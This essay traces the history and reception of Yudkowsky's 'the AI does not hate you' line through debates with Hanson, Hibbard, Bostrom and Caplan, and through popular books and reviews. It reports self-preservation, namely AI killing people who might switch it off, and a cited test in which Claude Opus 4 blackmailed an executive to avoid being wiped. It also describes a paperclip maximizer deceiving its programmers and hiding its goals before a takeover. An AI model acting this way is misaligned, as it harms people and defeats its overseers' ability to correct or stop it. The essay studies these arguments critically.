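The AI in the scenario also has no rivals. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some key threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. He argues that this has already happened once. Chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, but humans crossed a key threshold slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology.

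If there is such an effect, the first AI has to be Friendly, and Yudkowsky recommends planning for that case. If no sharp jumps occur, he thinks it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. An unFriendly AI would then face opposition and might not be able to do as it liked with the solar system.

Hanson wrote in June 2006 that he got stuck at this point. He did not see why a single, fairly isolated AI would suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky was relying on intuitions he hadn't spelled out. In Hanson's view, knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can share it. Genes spread through a species, so one family contributes little compared with what it gets from the rest. Ideas spread through the human economy in the same way. Sharing ideas within one's own head is far easier than explaining them to someone else, yet most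 innovation still comes from ideas people exchange. An AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing knowledge internally, as well as much better ways of producing it. Otherwise others could copy its improvements or trade for them, and the AI would be one more participant in a world that was improving as a whole.

Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees partly supports both men. Humans did leave chimpanzees behind, partly because chimpanzees couldn't read human books or buy human tools. But it took an entire species whose members learned from each other. If AIs can learn from one another as easily as from themselves, the example suggests that AIs as a group might overtake us, which is alarming, but not that one of them would overtake the rest.

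Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this again on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008, and then in a live debate. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson still thought it "quite unlikely" that one AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

### If the infrastructure isn't nanotechnology

Yudkowsky is less committed to molecular nanotechnology than the atoms line suggests. He writes "or other rapid infrastructure" more than once, and says there may be other ways to act quickly on the world. The AI also doesn't have to invent the technology. In one scenario he imagines, a benign group of governments develops nanotechnology and prevents the obvious accidents, but somebody then uses the very powerful computers that nanotechnology makes possible to build an unFriendly AI by brute force.

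The atoms line itself is harder to separate from nanotechnology. An AI with a huge number of fast robots and ordinary factories could make the Earth uninhabitable but might have no use for the carbon in a human body. Such an AI would fit the broad reading of the line but not the literal one.

His warning about detailed stories applies here too. If a sharp jump, a lone first mover and nanotechnology each had a 70% chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be about 34%. They aren't independent, because a sharp jump would give rivals less time to catch up and would help the AI develop nanotechnology. The chance of all three could therefore be well above the product of their separate chances, but it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one.

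### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Yudkowsky expects people to build an unFriendly AI by mistake. They might aim at the wrong thing, for example by programming an AI to bring about communism, which would commit it to a means even if the results were bad. Or their code might not do what they thought it did. His example of this is a proposal that Hibbard published in 2001.

Hibbard wanted to build machines whose basic emotion was unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness acted as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.

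Yudkowsky replied with a story about the US Army, which he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The extra photographs followed the same pattern, so they hadn't exposed the problem. Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's AI might likewise count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human, and fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

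Hibbard objected the day after the June draft went out. He wrote that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool a superintelligence because it would recognise human expressions better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's AI has to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. He called these assumptions contradictory and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

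Yudkowsky answered that the mistake looks stupid only by comparison with what the programmers wanted. The AI is the code itself, not a reader who has been handed the code and asked to check it for errors. While the AI is too weak to make molecular smiley faces, the programmers have no occasion to correct that goal, and once it can make them, it is too powerful to correct.

Six days later, Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's objection. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile, but said this didn't mean it would sort them the way somebody else wanted. If the training examples are three human smiles, labeled good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled not good, then "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all of them. When the AI later sees a smiley, nothing in the picture shows which rule its makers intended.

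Even in a small case, the examples leave a lot undecided. A three-by-three-pixel black-and-white picture can take 2⁹, or 512, forms, and there are 2⁵¹² ways to sort those forms into good and bad. If you label 100 of them, 2⁴¹² ways, or about 10¹²⁴, still fit your labels. Which of these a learning system learns depends on how it is built, and more computing power doesn't make it the one you intended.

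I think Yudkowsky was right on this point. The AI could know what a human face is and still prefer the smiley, which resolves Hibbard's contradiction. But Yudkowsky's argument shows only that a system *can* learn the wrong rule, not that it will or how far that rule would be from the intended one. He still told Hibbard flatly that the proposal would destroy the world. How often learning goes wrong in this way depends on the learning method and the examples, and neither man could test his claim on a superintelligence.

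Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an old idea. By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recognition of happiness with one that would keep learning from whether people agreed with it. Yudkowsky thought the new version would have the same problem, with tiny molecular loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" in place of the smiley faces. He kept the passage and added a footnote mentioning the newer proposal and directing readers to Hibbard's reply.

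The dispute matters to the atoms line because Yudkowsky assumes there, without argument, that the AI is unFriendly. Hibbard was trying to build an AI with human happiness as its central value. If Yudkowsky is right about what could go wrong, even an AI built with that aim can end up with goals that leave people out. The smiley-face AI would value something that resembles human happiness, but it would value people only as a source of smiles, and it could get far more smiles by using their atoms.

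## How did Bostrom and other theorists turn it into a general argument?

In Yudkowsky's chapter, the AI uses people's atoms because it has machines that build things out of atoms. Between 2008 and 2014, he, Bostrom and others worked out an argument that doesn't depend on any particular machine. They reasoned that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that people are made of resources and live on them. This argument is stronger than the chapter's story because it assumes less about technology, and it also depends less on the human body, which is the part of the atoms line that people remember.

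### Scarce resources

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008, the same year as Yudkowsky's chapter. He argued that an AI that can modify itself tends to turn itself into something close to an optimizer, whatever its goal, because a less wasteful version of itself will achieve more. An optimizer makes full use of anything scarce, so greed follows from pursuing a goal efficiently and doesn't have to be programmed in.

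In the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky and colleagues relied on Omohundro. They argued that AIs could endanger people because humans need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for them. They thought this likelier than a "robot rebellion" in which AIs come to resent their low status, which they dismissed as science fiction. Superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and autonomous robots, they argued, could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If using that energy for something else served the AIs' goals better than supporting human life, people would probably not survive.

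The published paper doesn't quote the atoms line, although it would have fitted well and Yudkowsky was the first-named author. The AIs in the paper's scenario have robots instead of molecular machines, and they seek energy. They don't take people's bodies apart, but people die because too little energy is left for them. This is the broad reading of the line, and it could hold even if molecular nanotechnology turned out to be impossible.

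The paper gives another reason to expect greedy AIs, which it credits to earlier work by Bostrom. AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure would end up with values that made them reproduce as much as possible, and would rather spend resources on reproducing than on humans. They wouldn't have to work out that resources are useful, because making copies uses resources. But this argument applies only to AIs that reproduce and compete, and the AI in Yudkowsky's chapter has no competitors.

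Omohundro's argument depends on resources being "scarce". An AI that could get enough energy without touching ours would have no reason to take ours, so the argument applies only to AIs with goals for which no amount of resources is enough. Bostrom tried to show that nearly all goals are like that.

### Goals that never have enough

Bostrom defended two theses in "The Superintelligent Will", published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Yudkowsky had denied this in the 1990s, when he expected a superintelligence to discard the goals its programmers gave it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with "any of a wide range of final goals" will pursue similar intermediate goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence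 might not care about us, and if instrumental convergence is also true, it would probably still want things that we need.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers the objection that an AI might want only enough hardware to run its own mind. People acquire far more than they need, but much of this is to gain status, mates and influence, and an AI might not have these social motives. Bostrom replies that the value of a resource depends on what you can make from it. A superintelligence could use more computers to think faster and for longer, and more matter to build backups and defences. Even if it cared only about what happened on one planet, it could use material from elsewhere to fortify that planet, or to calculate how to run it better.

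Some of these uses might add very little. Bostrom thinks they would be worthwhile anyway, because getting resources would become far easier. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from whatever it finds. Once an AI had built a working probe, it could start colonising much of the observable universe with a single launch. Bostrom had told Brown in 1999 that an AI would take our atoms even for a slight benefit, and here he explained why a slight benefit could be enough.

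In his view, modest goals don't solve the problem either. If programmers ask an AI for a million paperclips, it will keep checking its work, like the one asked for 32, because it can never be certain it has succeeded. If it puts the chance of failure at ε, further work could raise its chance of success by up to ε, while stopping wouldn't raise it at all. A looser target, anywhere from 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, doesn't help, because ε still isn't zero.

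The programmers could instead change how the AI makes decisions, so that it accepts the first plan it finds with a 95% chance of success. Bostrom objects that this plan might happen to be the one that maximises the probability of success, with all the infrastructure that would require. This is a much weaker objection. An AI that maximises has a reason to keep expanding if it loses nothing by doing so. An AI that settles for 95% might also expand, but Bostrom doesn't show that it is likely to. He also allows that a goal could include a penalty for large effects on the world. So "almost any goal" means almost any goal of an agent that maximises and loses nothing by acquiring more resources.

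Bostrom also makes exceptions for weak agents and for agents with equally powerful rivals. If an agent has no easy way to get resources or turn them into something useful, acquiring more may not be worth the effort. If it has equally powerful rivals, they may have already taken everything. He admits that we don't fully understand how a superintelligence would act if it suspected that there were others. The general argument therefore doesn't depend on nanotechnology, but it still relies on the chapter's assumption that one AI is far ahead of everyone else.

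### "Conveniently located atoms"

Bostrom's own version of the atoms line is in chapter 8 of the book, "Is the default outcome doom?". He argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to shape the future as it liked. Its final goal might have nothing to do with people, and it would probably have reason to acquire unlimited resources. He points out that our bodies are made of useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", and that people need many other local resources to survive and flourish. He concludes that humanity could easily become extinct, and quickly.

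Bostrom's argument supplies the premises that Yudkowsky's sentence leaves unstated. Instrumental convergence implies that the AI would have a use for our atoms, and its strategic advantage would let it take them. The premise that nothing in its goals counts against taking them has the least support, because the orthogonality thesis implies only that such an AI is possible. To argue that it is likely, Bostrom adds that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is technically a lot easier to build than one that cares about human welfare, so people may end up with something like the first unless they make a special effort. Neither thesis implies this engineering claim, which might be true of some ways of building AI and false of others.

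"Conveniently located" means that a machine that starts out on Earth can get at atoms here more easily than atoms on Jupiter. But the rock under our feet is as convenient as we are, so an argument based only on our atoms would have to show that human bodies are worth collecting. The other local resources matter more to Bostrom's conclusion, which would follow even without the atoms, because an AI that took the farmland, water and sunlight would kill us anyway.

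The same chapter retells the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, and Bostrom adds that the AI's computing material would include the atoms of the people who once cared about the answer. He calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal. Yudkowsky had attributed the story to an imaginary sceptic in 2001, but Bostrom uses it as an example of how a real project could fail.

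### The off switch

In interviews about the book, Bostrom gave atoms as his second reason why an AI could be dangerous to humans. When Miles asked him in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* why an AI that seeks resources could be dangerous, he answered that an AI that wanted to make paperclips would soon realise that it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off and then there would be fewer paperclips. He then mentioned that human bodies contain a lot of atoms that could be made into paperclips. He gave the two reasons in the same order in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) and in Oxford University Press's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014).

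Bostrom also told Oxford University Press that "most possible final goals" would have similar implications, a broader claim than the one he made in 2012 about a wide range of goals. The broader claim is harder to defend, since there is no obvious way to count possible goals. And even if most of them are deadly, people who build an AI don't choose its goal at random.

A reader of that interview, Martin Tornberg, commented that no superhuman intelligence would want to maximise paperclips because it isn't "even a remotely intelligent goal". He thought such a being would recognise the beauty in all living things. Yudkowsky believed much the same in 1996, and the orthogonality thesis directly contradicts this view.

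Miles asked whether programmers could limit the AI to 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that it would still want to eliminate humans, because they could shut it off before it finished. Once it had made its thousand paperclips, it might build a counting apparatus at least as big as a planet. He didn't mention human atoms this time, and a thousand one-gram paperclips take only a kilogram of steel.

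He told Miles about another possible future, in which many AIs are at roughly the same level. You could copy a digital mind in a minute, so their numbers might grow until each earned only enough to keep itself running, which is probably less than a human needs to live on. People could then no longer support themselves by working and would most likely die out, though some might live off their investments if society held together. In this scenario no AI has to take anyone's body or remove anyone as a threat.

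Miles also quotes a passage about horses from the book. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. After cars and tractors replaced them, owners sold many to meatpackers, who turned them into dog food, bone meal, leather and glue. The owners presumably had nothing against horses, but the animals' work was no longer worth more than their bodies.

### An opportunity cost in paperclips

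In 2016, Yudkowsky described an AI's choice in similar terms when he challenged Caplan. A paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, he wrote, but leaving you alive would mean "a number of foregone paperclips". Since the AI cares only about paperclips, it can use them to measure every term of the inequality G > C + L. G is the number of paperclips your matter would add, C is the number lost by collecting and processing it, and L is the number the AI would gain from having you alive, perhaps because you work in its factory. The opportunity cost of leaving you alive is then G − C − L. If G is 50, C is 10 and L is 15, the AI would end up with 25 fewer paperclips by sparing you, so it takes you apart. If you learn to run a second machine and L rises to 45, the AI is 5 paperclips better off with you alive.

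Bostrom's worry about the off switch needs one more term. Let T be the number of paperclips the AI expects to lose because you might help to stop it. It is better off without you if

G + T > C + L.

The switch might matter more than the atoms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI expects to make 10²⁰ paperclips, and your being alive adds one in a trillion to the chance that somebody stops it. Then T is 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹², or a hundred million paperclips. A 70-kilogram body would make at most 70,000 one-gram paperclips, even if the AI could turn every atom of it into steel.

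But T shrinks as the AI becomes harder to stop, and it is zero for the AI in Yudkowsky's chapter, which nobody can oppose. An AI might therefore have most reason to kill people as threats while it is still vulnerable, and to use them as material once it isn't. A vulnerable AI also has to consider that an attack might fail, which raises C, and it might find it easier to guard the switch than to kill everyone who could reach it.

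In the part of the challenge that Caplan agreed with, Yudkowsky had also written that paperclip maximizers would want to improve themselves, persuade their programmers that they were friendly, and hide their real goals until they were nearly certain of winning. So Caplan accepted that a paperclip maximizer would take your atoms if it could, and that it would deceive people to reach the point where it could.

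He doubted that real AIs would be able to do it, which is a dispute about C. He thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky over sudden jumps in capability. He also complained that Yudkowsky had spoken of a "possibility" instead of giving a probability and a time frame. In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that only probabilities matter, but he wrote that nobody had good knowledge of the dates. He did say he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it was still going on two years after an AI could pass for human in an hour's conversation that tested every human ability.

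Caplan also questioned whether AIs would have such goals. This objection concerns L, which would be high for an AI that valued people. He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because humanity isn't automatically nice either. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion required the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being "dangerously un-nice". Caplan found that plausible, but only because he expected many governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose. This scared him no more than the un-nice governments we already have. He was even a little less worried with AIs playing a greater role, given how much human error and passion have mattered in nuclear politics.

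Several of Caplan's readers thought this was too quick. One of them, John, pointed out that the statement Caplan had agreed with seems to imply that people could easily build a dangerous AI by accident, so it wouldn't take a malevolent government. Another, roystgnr, had repaired bugs that corrupted files, hard drives and video memory, and had always begun by restoring from a backup. He noted that the universe, as far as we know, doesn't have one. A third, Swami, argued that people in a group are nice to each other because they depend on each other. In terms of the inequality, the people around us have a high L, and an AI that didn't depend on us would lack that reason to be nice.

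John is right that Caplan can't consistently hold that an AI has to be malicious to be dangerous. But Caplan can still hold that AIs indifferent to people will be rare, or too weak to do much harm. Yudkowsky asked whether Caplan thought that a paperclip maximizer smarter than us would be harmless, that paperclip maximizers would never get much smarter than us, or that nobody was likely to build one except on purpose. Caplan had already ruled out the first answer by agreeing about the atoms. The other two fit what he had written, and neither depends on how useful a human body is.

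Another reader, James of Seattle, wondered why everyone imagined a single paperclip maximizer while the rest of the world stood by. He thought a society of AIs was much more likely, some of which would act like Interpol and hunt down dangerous ones. A very smart paperclip maximizer would then do better to cooperate than to risk being turned off. If so, C is high even for a very capable AI, which fits Bostrom's exception for agents with powerful rivals. Mark Bahner replied that such a force might protect AIs from each other but not protect humans, just as humans have no Interpol to protect squirrels.

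## How did the line reach the general public?

Yudkowsky published the atoms line in an academic collection. It reached a wider audience through other people's books and articles, and later through his own essay in a news magazine. Some writers copied it exactly, while others shortened it or gave it a new ending. The advice that went with it also changed, from building AI very carefully in 2013 to no longer building it in 2023.

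### "Indifference is not enough"

The documentary film-maker James Barrat quoted the line in 2013 in *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* gives the line exactly as it appears in the 2008 chapter and attributes it to Yudkowsky, identified as a research fellow at MIRI. Many of Barrat's readers were probably new to the argument behind it. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, a blog review by someone who knew Barrat, notes that the case for AI as the most important issue had until then hardly spread beyond science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts".

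In the Mouth of Dorkness' *Book Review* (2013), published that November, shows how one reader outside that circle responded to the book. The reviewer distrusted people who preach fear of new technology, and had never much believed that a superior being must be malicious. But the reviewer couldn't find fault with Barrat's argument, and thought the atoms line summed up its most chilling idea. Yudkowsky's words about hate and love were meant for readers like this. He doesn't believe in evil robots either, so not believing in them is no reason to dismiss the line.

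The same reviewer compared Barrat with the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, because both imagine something so far beyond our understanding that we would stand no chance against it. The comparison only partly fits Yudkowsky's AI. We couldn't predict its methods, but its reason for killing people is easy to understand. It would use their atoms as material, as a builder uses stone from a quarry.

A reviewer for the book site Fresh Fiction drew the lesson from Barrat's use of the line that "friendliness is essential, indifference is not enough". The reviewer also concluded that we should make sure AIs are friendly when they appear, and that time was running out. Yudkowsky had made a very similar argument in 2008, that people should work out how to build a Friendly AI before anyone built one that wasn't.

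Barrat also worried about dangers the line doesn't cover. In another passage on the Goodreads page, he imagines asking an AI for happiness. It might attach you to life support and endlessly stimulate your brain's pleasure centres. This AI isn't indifferent in the sense used here, because its goal is about you. Your death would set back that goal, so it has no reason to use your atoms for something else, but it would still harm you. As with Yudkowsky's AI that fills the galaxy with smiley faces, the problem is a badly specified goal, although this one requires a living person.

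### Paperclips in the press

Some popular accounts made the same point with paperclips, and the atoms line and the paperclip example became hard to separate. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* has the line as its motto. The page presents the thought experiment as showing that even an AI designed competently and without malice could destroy humanity. The example uses paperclips, it explains, because nobody is likely to build an AI to maximize them and because they stir up no feelings, whereas readers might get distracted by the merits of an AI that was trying to cure cancer or win a war.

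Pairing the line with paperclips is natural, but it makes the line seem narrower than it is. Yudkowsky was writing about any unFriendly AI that had the technology to rearrange matter. Someone who first sees the sentence above an article on paperclips may think it is about paperclips, and so that the whole danger depends on somebody giving an AI a very silly goal.

In a column on AI, the writer Michael Shermer quoted Yudkowsky on how fast an artificial mind could think, including the remark about neurons that directly follows the atoms line in the 2008 chapter. But the example he called paradigmatic was Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which turns to "any available atoms" because it has used up its first supply of raw materials. The AI in Yudkowsky's chapter rearranges the whole solar system because it can, without running out of anything first.

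Prospect, a British magazine, included a condition that short versions tend to omit. In its account of Bostrom's example, the AI controls robotic machinery with "super-advanced abilities for assembling materials from atoms". This shows readers that the AI needs a remarkable technology as well as an unfortunate goal, and lets them judge how likely each is. The article also quotes a much more modest worry, that a machine with an innocent-sounding goal might encourage people to put off having children because they might then need fertility treatment. The machine would be harming people without hating them, which is the broad reading of the atoms line, and it would need only influence over what people read.

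Other people learned the idea from a game. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* describes an online game whose players try to make as many paperclips as possible. They buy upgrades that automate more of the work, until the game practically plays itself. The author admitted to being one of several staff members who had quickly become addicted. The player plays as the AI and aims to convert all the matter in the universe into paperclips. Players can understand that the AI isn't angry because they aren't angry themselves and only want the number to go up. By November 2023, somebody had sent thousands of real paperclips to OpenAI's offices as a prank to warn about an AI apocalypse.

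### Six words on a cover

The British science writer Tom Chivers used the first six words of the line as the title of his book *The AI does not hate you* (Weidenfeld & Nicolson, 2019). The book is about the rationalists, the community around LessWrong that tries to think more clearly and worries a good deal about AI.

Without the rest of the sentence, those six words sound like good news. Someone who didn't know the line might have expected the book to be about how people exaggerate the dangers of AI, so reviewers explained the joke. The dw2blog reviewer, for example, found the subtitle, which mentions a "Race to Save the World", straightforward enough, but thought the title needed more explanation and quoted the sentence in full.

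In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the line to mean that unless we are extremely careful to give a superhuman AI values that match ours, it might wipe us out almost instantly as a by-product of pursuing whatever it values. He compared this with what humans did to woolly mammoths and moas (large flightless birds of New Zealand) and are now doing to gorillas and rhinos.

Gorillas mostly fit the broad reading, "by-product", since people clear forests for reasons that have little to do with gorillas. Moas are nearer to the literal reading, because people hunted them for food. They died because their bodies were useful, and extinction was the by-product. Rhinos are also killed for their bodies, since poachers want the horn. Aaronson's list therefore contains both ways an indifferent species can wipe out another, and neither requires anyone to hate the animals. The examples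 don't support "almost instantly", because all these species lasted for generations after people began to threaten them. Supporting that part of the claim requires Yudkowsky's argument about rapid infrastructure.

Chivers took his title from the atoms line, which states its claim without any probability, but he was less certain and spent much of the book deciding how seriously to take it. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), he wrote that he didn't think AI was definitely going to destroy humanity, but that he didn't think it was unlikely enough to ignore. He saw "a small but non-negligible probability" that people would one day look back and think that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the SL4 mailing list and LessWrong had saved the world.

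In *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Chivers tells the head of a rationalist training organisation that he is scared for his children, a moment the *TLS* reviewer picked out. *Book review*, a LessWrong post by someone who knew many of the people Chivers wrote about, called the book a sympathetic portrait by a "quasi-outsider" and said that he had explained clearly and simply why some people expect AI to create large risks this century.

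Chivers also believed that the rationalists had already won part of the argument. He wrote that they had made AI as an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) a mainstream idea, discussed by "sensible, grown-up people" and not only "fringe nerds on an email list". Six years earlier, the Scientific American blog had described a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts. Neither writer offers figures, and each had a reason to think the subject important, but a major publisher put half of Yudkowsky's aphorism on a cover, which is at least a sign of change.

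The publisher dropped it for the paperback, which went on sale under a new title on 7 January 2021, according to Hachette's *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021). The *TLS* story above uses the new title. The publisher doesn't seem to have explained the change. Unlike the old title, the new one makes it clear to a buyer that the book is about rationalists and, by echoing Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, that it is meant to be fun. The description on Hachette's page opens with the question of whether paperclips are going to destroy life as we know it.

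Bookshare's description of the retitled book, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, also includes the line, but with one word missing. Yudkowsky wrote "made out of atoms", and Bookshare has "made of atoms". Aaronson and dw2blog drop the same word from otherwise exact quotations, so all three probably copied the line from Chivers. The missing word doesn't change the meaning, but it shows that people were now quoting the line from a book that quoted the chapter.

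### Yudkowsky rewrites it for *TIME*

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky used the line in an essay for TIME. An open letter published the same day asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In his view, the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die.

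Yudkowsky argued in the essay that if people build such an AI without much more preparation and scientific insight, it probably won't do what they want or care about them, or about sentient life in general. Without that caring, "the AI does not love you, nor does it hate you", he wrote, "and you are made of atoms it can use for something else". He put the sentence in quotation marks, as though repeating a familiar saying, but the wording differed from the 2008 version, which mentioned hate before love.

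The new order suits the line's place in the *TIME* essay. Yudkowsky had just been writing about whether an AI would care for us, so he began by denying love. In 2008 he had begun by denying hate, because he had spent many pages warning readers against imagining an AI as a person with a grudge. He also replaced "but" with "and". The "but" made sense in 2008 because readers might have started to relax on hearing that the AI doesn't hate them. By this point in the *TIME* essay, he had already predicted that everyone would die, so readers had no such hope for him to correct.

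The passage that follows is harder to reconcile with the line, because it presents the AI as an opponent. Yudkowsky compares humanity with a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player, and with the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. He then asks the reader to visualise "a hostile superhuman AI". He may have meant only that its actions would be as bad for us as an enemy's, and he had remarked in 2008 that indifference is often hard to distinguish from hostility. Still, a reader could easily come away picturing an angry AI, despite having just read that it wouldn't hate anyone.

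He was more careful about consciousness. He wrote that the danger doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, because it comes from powerful systems that search hard for ways to meet complicated criteria. So when he denies that the AI loves or hates you, he leaves open whether it has feelings, and the question is what it is trying to bring about.

The essay also describes how an AI could get at the atoms. An AI that starts out on the internet could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then use the proteins to build artificial life or go straight to what he calls "postbiological molecular manufacturing". He had described nearly the same route in his 2006 draft of the chapter, where a courier delivers the molecules. Laboratories were already selling such services then, but whether an AI could get from mail-order proteins to molecular machines was just as uncertain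 in 2023.

The practical conclusion had changed. In 2008, Yudkowsky followed the atoms line with a paragraph about how much good a Friendly AI could do with the same machines, and he used the chapter as a whole to invite people to work on building one. In 2023 he still thought it was possible in principle to make an AI care about people, but he wrote that nobody was ready or knew how, and that learning could very reasonably take thirty years or more. So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that governments should cap the computing power anyone may use, track every specialised chip sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

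That last demand seems to have caused much more controversy than the atoms line. The next day, Yudkowsky added a note objecting to descriptions of his proposal as a call for "violence". He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that he had only been frank about what enforcing his proposal could require. A day later he denied having suggested nuclear strikes. He said he had meant that countries should be ready to bomb such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. A reader could accept the atoms line but reject all of this, for instance because they doubt that a ban could work or think the risk of nuclear war is worse.

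*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a post discussing the essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), reports that the essay came up at a White House press briefing. The post compares a clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film about scientists who can't get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously. Ten years earlier, the line had circulated in the small circle where Barrat found it. Now reporters at the White House were asking about an essay that contained it, though not necessarily about the line itself.

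### The 2025 book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) made the argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. In the book's large online supplement, they sometimes make the case about resources without using the line. Soares had earlier worked with Benson-Tilsen on the formal model of indifferent agents.

One page of the supplement, *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, answers people who think an AI would have no interest in the physical world. The page points out that humans evolved above ground and have no natural feelings about what lies a hundred metres down, but we dig enormous pit mines because we want things made from metal. We make silage, which is fermented grass, to feed the cattle we eat. The things we value in themselves make up only a small part of the world, and we use much of the rest to get them. An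 AI might likewise have no feelings about matter and still want it to build and cool more computers and to launch probes that collect more matter.

The supplement's version explains the second half of the atoms line better than the line itself does, because it uses examples that nobody disputes to show how something can be useful to an agent that has no interest in it. It is also much less frightening. The atoms line puts you in the place of the ore, while the supplement makes you the miner and leaves you to work out what the ore would be if an AI were doing the mining.

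The supplement also argues for the premise that Bostrom had supported least, that nothing in the AI's goals counts against taking our matter. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares make two points that many of their answers share. Humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. The first point is about our usefulness as workers or trading partners, and the second is about our welfare as a goal in itself. Both are reasons to think that L in the inequality G > C + L, what the AI would lose by our deaths, is close to zero. They go well beyond saying that the AI doesn't love you, because an AI that doesn't love you could still very slightly prefer that you stay alive, and if it had a galaxy's resources, that slight preference might be enough to save us.

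Reviewers remembered the line anyway. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* quotes the original in full and calls it "the memetic quote", meaning the one that spread from person to person. The reviewer places it in the basic story, in which an AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable, its values turn out nothing like the intended ones, and keeping humans alive isn't the most efficient way to get whatever it wants. According to the review, people told this story on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008, and it also takes up about two thirds of the new book. The reviewer complains that some things have happened since. For this reviewer, the line stands for an argument that its authors haven't brought up to date.

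The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (29 September 2025) uses only the second half of the line. It says that a superintelligence would have utterly foreign goals, to which humans would be irrelevant, and that, as Yudkowsky "has said elsewhere", you are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. The word "irrelevant" stands in reasonably well for the missing words about hate and love.

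However, the evidence the article gives around the quotation doesn't show that an AI would want anyone's atoms. To show that AIs already have motives of this sort, the article describes a test in which the chatbot Claude Opus 4 learned that its servers would be wiped that afternoon and blackmailed an executive by threatening to reveal an affair. This is self-preservation, which fits Bostrom's argument about the off switch. The article also retells a story from the book, but most of the deaths it describes are caused by failing crops and rising heat.

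The article also quotes two critics, who attack different premises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called the book's story "crap", denies that AI has goals of its own, and without goals it has no use for atoms. He also denies that machines could take the atoms, at least soon. He said that someone chased by a killer robot could just shut the door, because the robot wouldn't be able to open it. This is a fair point about the robots Brooks has spent decades building, but Yudkowsky's AI acts through laboratories and people, and could use a virus, which a shut door wouldn't stop.

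Aaronson, who had explained the line in his review of Chivers, told The Spectator that he put the chance of AI killing us all at 2 per cent or higher. He agreed with much of the regulation and testing that Yudkowsky's side wanted, but he would weigh the danger against what AI might do about disease, nuclear war and climate change. In the same article, Soares guessed that someone born today was more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Both men understand the line in much the same way, but they disagree about how often its assumptions will turn out to be true, and the line offers no evidence about that.

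### Ants, invoices and agents

Some writers have kept the first half of the line and changed the ending. In October 2025, World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* discussed the vengeful machines of popular fiction, from *The Matrix* to *Terminator*, and suggested that we flatter ourselves by imagining our creations would bother to be our enemies. It proposed a superintelligent machine that wants nothing to do with us. The machine isn't cruel and doesn't hate us, but we matter to it about as much as ants do to us, "a mild annoyance at worst".

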